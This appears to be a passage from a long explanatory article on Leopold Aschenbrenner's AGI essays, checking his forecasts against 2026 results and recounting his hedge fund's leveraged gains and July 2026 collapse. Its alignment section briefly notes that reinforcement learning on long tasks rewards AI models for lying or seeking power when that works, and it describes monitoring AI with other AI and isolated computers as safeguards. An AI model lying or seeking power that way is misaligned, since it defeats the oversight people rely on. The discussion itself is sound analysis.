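Aschenbrenner argued that if AGI was this close, AI companies were guarding national secrets with start-up security. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The methods for building it can leak in an hour's conversation. He estimated that a few years of secret methods could be worth as much as a computer 10 to 100 times larger. He wanted companies to start with the precautions of a secretive trading firm. Later, with government help, they would move to data centres cut off from the internet, have vetted staff work in secure facilities, and require several people to approve any code before it runs.

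The usual objection is that such measures slow research. Aschenbrenner replied that a company that slows by 10% on its own may lose to its rivals, but if all of them slow by 10%, the United States keeps 90% of its pace and doesn't give away its whole lead.

His plan for alignment had two stages. Researchers would first align models somewhat more capable than themselves, using AI assistants to point out errors, "lie detectors" based on a model's internal activity, and methods that built on the kind of generalization he had studied at OpenAI. They would also read the model's written reasoning for as long as it stayed in plain English. The aligned models would then do the research needed to align their successors. He expected some of this to fail, so he also wanted defences such as isolated computers, AI systems that monitor other AI systems, and models that have never learned much biology or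 chemistry.

The plan is in tension with the forecast. Aschenbrenner advised developers to wait as long as possible before using reinforcement learning to train models on the outcomes of long tasks, because this rewards lying or seeking power whenever those work. But he also expected reinforcement learning to help turn chatbots into agents that could complete long projects alone.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, replied to the essays in June 2024. He agreed that superintelligence was close and dangerous but disagreed that alignment could be solved in time. He considered controllable superintelligence far more speculative than superintelligence itself, so he thought a country that won the race would destroy itself along with everyone else. Aschenbrenner had already granted that muddling through was "in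 some sense a terrible plan". He was optimistic because deep learning generalizes well. For example, a model that learns good behaviour from human ratings in English also tends to behave well in French. He accepted that this might not hold for vastly superhuman systems. The plan therefore depends on whether the first stage produces models that can be trusted with the second, and humans will struggle to check those models' work.

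Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to keep a healthy lead over China, perhaps two years, and to use part of it for safety, for example by delaying six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. He thought nobody would dare to slow down with a lead of only two months. He believed China was still in the race despite export controls on chips. He estimated that Chinese AI chips were only two to three times worse for the money than Nvidia's, and that in the past decade China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. If China also stole the algorithms, it could catch up. He dismissed a safety treaty as unstable because a lead of a few months might be decisive and either side could gain it by cheating.

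Countries that are behind in a race for AI dominance have reason to sabotage the leading project before it succeeds. The leader could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate its rivals. Aschenbrenner wrote that the incentives for first strikes would at first be "tremendous". To reduce this danger, he proposed offering China non-interference and a share of the benefits once the United States was clearly going to win. That offer may come too late, because a rival has most reason to attack just before the lead becomes permanent.

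In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the government would be running the effort by 2027 or 2028. He was mainly describing what he expected, though he also thought it was the only sane option. The arrangement might resemble a defence contract. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He argued that no start-up could keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive should control such a powerful weapon.

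He trusted courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders to keep the government in check. But he also warned that a dictator with robotic soldiers would no longer have to fear disobedience. Robotic soldiers would weaken the same check in a democracy. He left the design of the project largely open. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes four priorities and seven safety features for a project under direct US government control. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that parts from existing supply chains could carry Chinese sabotage or surveillance devices into the data centres, and that moving production to the United States would take years.

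### The forecasts at the end of 2026

| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World AI investment of about $500 billion a year | 2026 | Met |
| Largest training cluster has about a million H100-class chips, uses 1 gigawatt and costs tens of billions of dollars | 2026 | Probably met |
| A big technology company earns AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | Missed, judging by OpenAI |
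| AI beats PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025 or 2026 | Met |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Alignment is reliable enough to hand over alignment research | Before the intelligence explosion | Not yet due |
| The government runs the AGI effort | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |

The newsletter *Investing in the Singularity* put the big cloud companies' AI capital spending at about $750 billion for 2026, 50% more than Aschenbrenner had forecast for the whole world. That would pay for many clusters of the size he expected, though total spending is only indirect evidence of the size of the largest one. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he forecast total investment of over $1 trillion in 2027 and a cluster costing hundreds of billions by 2028. He expected a single trillion-dollar cluster by about 2030, which would use more than a fifth of current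 US electricity production.

Revenue fell short of Aschenbrenner's forecast. OpenAI's revenue had been doubling every six months, and he extended that trend to $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026 for a company such as Microsoft or Google. Fortune reported in "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating" (December 2026) that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. It had been $2 billion in February 2024, so it doubled about every seven months, and the slower pace cut the result nearly in half. OpenAI is an imperfect test because his milestone was for larger companies with many other ways to sell AI.

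The forecast about problem-solving came true on time. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem in mathematical analysis (OpenAI, "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding", October 2026).

Doing a researcher's whole job is harder. "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, without help. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models. Aschenbrenner had in mind an AI worker that could finish a weeks-long project alone. Even if the 46% applied to all of a researcher's work, and AI did that part instantly, research would go less than twice as fast. But the success rate had doubled from 23% in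 March, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, only three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline.

Aschenbrenner wanted very high confidence in alignment before each further jump in ability. METR's "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report" (October 2026) examined the conclusion by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited ability offers less protection as models improve, so this falls well short of the confidence Aschenbrenner wanted.

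He also warned that AI companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. Outsiders can hardly tell whether this happened, because a successful theft would probably stay secret.

The US government intervened in 2026, though not in the way Aschenbrenner had described. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice. In 2024 Aschenbrenner had named licensing among the plans that made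 "a category error", because he expected the government to take over developing advanced AI. So far the government has restricted what the companies release but left them to compete.

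## What did the investment fund bet on, and what happened to it?

Aschenbrenner founded Situational Awareness LP in 2024 to invest in the build-out that his essays forecast. It is a hedge fund, a private fund that pools money from wealthy people and institutions and can borrow and bet on falling prices. Goldman reported that its first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Carl Shulman, who had criticised the growth paper, became director of research. The fund's registration form of March 2026 lists him as owning between a quarter and half of the management firm.

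One investor asked Aschenbrenner why he had not started a venture capital fund to buy stakes in young AI companies. He replied that AGI would change the world economy so much that he could profit fully from it only in the most liquid markets, where investors can trade large amounts quickly. He told Patel that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x", and that capital would matter a great deal in the decade after AGI. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Goldman that the fund was also a way to gain a credible voice in finance.

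### From forecast to portfolio

The essays forecast that AI companies would need ever more chips, memory, electricity and buildings. The fund mostly bought the suppliers.

| What AI companies need | Holdings at various times, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Vistra, Constellation Energy, Bloom Energy (fuel cells) |
| Sites with large power connections | Core Scientific, IREN, Applied Digital, Cipher Mining |
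| Computing power to rent | CoreWeave, Nebius |
| Chips | Intel, Broadcom |
| Memory and storage | Sandisk, SK Hynix |
| Optical links between machines | Lumentum, Coherent |

The companies in the second row built their sites to mine Bitcoin, which takes huge amounts of electricity. Many are now converting those sites for AI because power connections are scarce. By October 2025 the fund owned 9.4% of Core Scientific. It also bet against software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit, expecting AI to soon replace their products.

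Large investment managers in the United States must report certain holdings every quarter on Form 13F. The fund's first such report, Situational Awareness LP's *Form 13F-HR* (2025), lists six US holdings worth $255 million at the end of 2024. A year later the fund had nearly 30, worth about $5.5 billion. The largest was Bloom Energy, according to Goldman's *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (2026).

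These totals are easy to misread because they include options, which are rights to buy shares (calls) or sell them (puts) at a set price. The fund reports each option at the full value of the shares it covers, though the option itself usually costs much less. In March 2025, for example, the fund listed Intel calls at about $459 million, which was the price of the 20 million shares they covered rather than what the fund had paid for the calls.

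The form leaves out short positions (bets on falling prices made by selling borrowed shares), most foreign shares, private stakes, cash and debt. Readers of the filings therefore could not see the fund's position in the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, its stake in Anthropic, its short positions in software or its bank loans. The form can also appear up to 45 days after the quarter ends. For the end of March 2026, the data site Arkolith counted $8.5 billion of puts and $1.4 billion of calls. The filing did not show how much the fund had borrowed or whether it would still hold those puts in July, so these figures were not enough to tell whether the fund was cautious.

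### The gains and the collapse

By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, and it had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. Hedgeweek, a trade publication, reported a return of roughly 270% for the first five months of 2026 and more than 1,000% since launch. The Decoder reported a return of 439% for the first half of 2026.

Part of this came from leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold more than investors' own money could buy. Suppose investors put in $1, the fund borrows $3, and it buys $4 of shares. If the shares rise by 25%, the fund gains $1 and investors have doubled their money, before interest. If the shares fall by 17%:

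loss = 17% × $4 = $0.68

investors' money left = $1 − $0.68 = $0.32

The fund now has $3.32 of shares and still owes $3, so its investors have $0.32 left, a loss of 68%. Its shares are worth more than ten times that amount. The lender will probably make a margin call, a demand for more cash or other collateral. To get back to $4 of shares for each $1 of investors' money, the fund can keep only $1.28 of shares and must sell $2.04, over 60% of what it has left. If the fund is large, its sales push prices down, which leads to more margin calls.

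Situational Awareness lost on both sides of its bets in July 2026. Investors worried that spending on AI was not bringing clear returns, and stocks such as SK Hynix and Sandisk fell by around 30%, according to Roytburg's (2026) Fortune article, *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. The software companies that the fund had bet against rose by a similar amount, according to The Free Press (2026). Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to sell. In a letter to investors seen by Sen and Saini (2026) of Reuters, Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability".

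Some banks had recently offered to lend the fund four or five times its capital, according to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*. Barclays had turned it away because it depended too heavily on one sector. As prices fell, the lenders demanded more collateral. Aschenbrenner tried to sell $3.5 billion of his Anthropic stake, but the deal fell through. After negotiating overnight, he sold most of the public portfolio at more than 10% below market value to Ken Griffin's investment firm Citadel before the market opened on July 30. He used the money to repay the banks.

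*Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reported that Citadel bought only the shares the fund had financed with loans. According to some later reports, Citadel bought the entire public portfolio.

The fund fell 67% in July but was still up about 80% for the year. These figures are consistent with its reported gain for the first half, which would have turned $100 invested on January 1 into $539 by the end of June. The July loss would have reduced that to about $178. The trading firm Jane Street, an investor in the fund, said its stake was flat for the year but still up since it first invested. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, partly on the fund and partly on its own bets in Asia, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026).

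### How large was the fund?

Reports of the fund's size before the collapse range from more than $20 billion to $45 billion. Part of the confusion is over whether they measure gross or net assets. The *Hedge Fund Monitor*, from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, distinguishes gross assets, everything a fund holds, from net assets, what belongs to investors after subtracting the fund's debts. Roytburg called the $45 billion "capital", which suggests net assets, while NDTV called it "assets", which could mean either. Zuckerman and colleagues wrote of "well over $20 billion" under management. The Energy Mag's *Aschenbrenner’s $24B AI Hedge Fund Unwinds Trades After Losses* attributes a figure of about $24 billion to CNBC.

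The July loss offers a check. Aschenbrenner said he had removed all leverage, so the roughly $10 billion left after the sale should have belonged to investors. If they had lost 67%, that was 33% of what they had at the start of the month:

$10 billion ÷ 0.33 ≈ $30 billion

The Anthropic stake was worth about $5 billion and, according to Hedgeweek, made up around 20% of the portfolio, which implies a similar total of about $25 billion. If investors had owned the full $45 billion, a 67% loss would have left them with about $15 billion. Most likely, they had $25 billion to $30 billion, and the $45 billion included borrowed money. This estimate relies on rounded numbers and assumes that little money entered or left the fund in July.

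It also casts doubt on the reported leverage. Roytburg, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that Aschenbrenner had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. If $45 billion was everything the fund held, it had borrowed less than one dollar for each dollar of investors' money. The higher ratio may cover only the shares bought with loans, or it may include short positions. It probably doesn't cover the whole fund, because with $4 of holdings for each $1 of investors' money, a 25% fall would have wiped out all of that money.

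### After the sale

In his letter, Aschenbrenner took full responsibility and promised to run the public portfolio without leverage while the firm learned from what had happened. He had chosen public markets because they were liquid, but in July he could sell his public shares only at a steep discount. The surviving fund's holdings were mostly private, and the largest part was the Anthropic stake he had failed to sell.

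He returned to public markets in September. By the end of the month, the fund held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian AI cloud company, along with smaller stakes in Bitcoin miners and call options on memory and power companies, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October. If the fund kept all its SharonAI shares, it lost about $255 million, or roughly 2.5% of a $10 billion portfolio. The filing lists only the fund's holdings on September 30, so the fund may have sold before the fall.

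In November the Financial Times reported that Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch with banks and investors, including a return to borrowing and a possible fundraising in 2027. Nothing was final, according to Hedgeweek's summary of the report, *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026). JPMorgan had withdrawn its loans, but he had talked to Jefferies, which had earlier refused the fund because of concerns about its hedging. The firm had grown from eight employees in a June filing to about 30, and was looking for a chief risk officer.

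A week later, Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reported that the fund was up 88.5% after fees for the year to the end of September. About 70% of its portfolio was in public companies after Anthropic listed on the stock market. Aschenbrenner said he might reduce the fund's exposure to Anthropic, though he remained very positive about its valuation.

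### Forecasting, borrowing and luck

The fund's gains support the essays' forecast that companies would spend enormous sums on AI. Companies did, and the fund profited because other investors had expected less. But someone who foresaw a boom in data centres and thought AGI was decades away could have bought the same shares, so the profits are weak evidence for AGI by 2027 and no evidence about whether anyone can align a superintelligence.

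Some of the gains also came from events outside the forecast. Intel's shares climbed in 2025 after the US government invested in the company and the chipmaker Nvidia bought a $5 billion stake. The fund's response to DeepSeek is a better example of skill. In January 2025, the Chinese company released a strong, cheap model and AI stocks fell. Graham Duncan, an investor in and adviser to the fund, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and Shulman had already been following DeepSeek, judged the fall an overreaction and bought.

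The collapse is equally weak evidence against the forecasts. The fund's main stocks rose on the day news of the sale came out, and *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (Sosnick, 2026) attributed the rally to the removal of a forced seller. An investor who had bought the same shares without borrowing could have waited for a recovery. The October fall is harder to dismiss, because the fund was no longer a forced seller. Investors again doubted that AI infrastructure would pay for itself, and Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast had been too high.

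The Free Press concluded that he had been right about the speed of AI and reckless with money. The hedge fund manager Cliff Asness told it, "You never go full Kelly." The Kelly rule gives the share of your money to stake on each bet to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. That share depends on your chance of winning, so an overconfident forecaster can stake too much and go broke even if he is right about the direction of events. For an even-money bet that you win with probability p, the share is 2p − 1. If you think you have an 80% chance of winning, you stake 60%. But if your real chance is 60%, you should stake only 20%, and staking 60% will shrink your money by about 8% per bet in the long run, even though you win more often than you lose.

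### The conflict of interest

Some of Aschenbrenner's former colleagues objected to the fund long before it got into trouble. One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that many people agreed with Aschenbrenner's arguments but disapproved of "stoking the U.S.-China race or raising money based off AGI hype". Another said Aschenbrenner either no longer considered existential risk a big deal or was arguably being disingenuous. A former strategist in effective altruism said a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital" to the AI build-out. Buying shares from another investor gives the company no money directly, but demand for its shares makes it easier for the company to raise more.

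Aschenbrenner's defenders reply that an investor stands to lose money if his forecast is wrong. Douglas described him as "literally putting my money where my mouth is", and a spokesperson said that almost all of his net worth was in the fund. Unlike a commentator, who may lose nothing by being wrong about AI, he lost a great deal in July.

That is a good reason to believe he was sincere about demand for chips and power. It is a weaker defence of his policy advice, because the fund's bets pay off if companies keep building, whether or not their AI is safe. In the essays he wanted the United States to be ready to spend months of its lead on safety, and such a pause could hurt the companies he invested in. His public statements could also move prices, since other investors studied his filings to copy his trades. Those filings didn't show his short positions or debts, so readers could not tell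 how much he would gain if people believed him.
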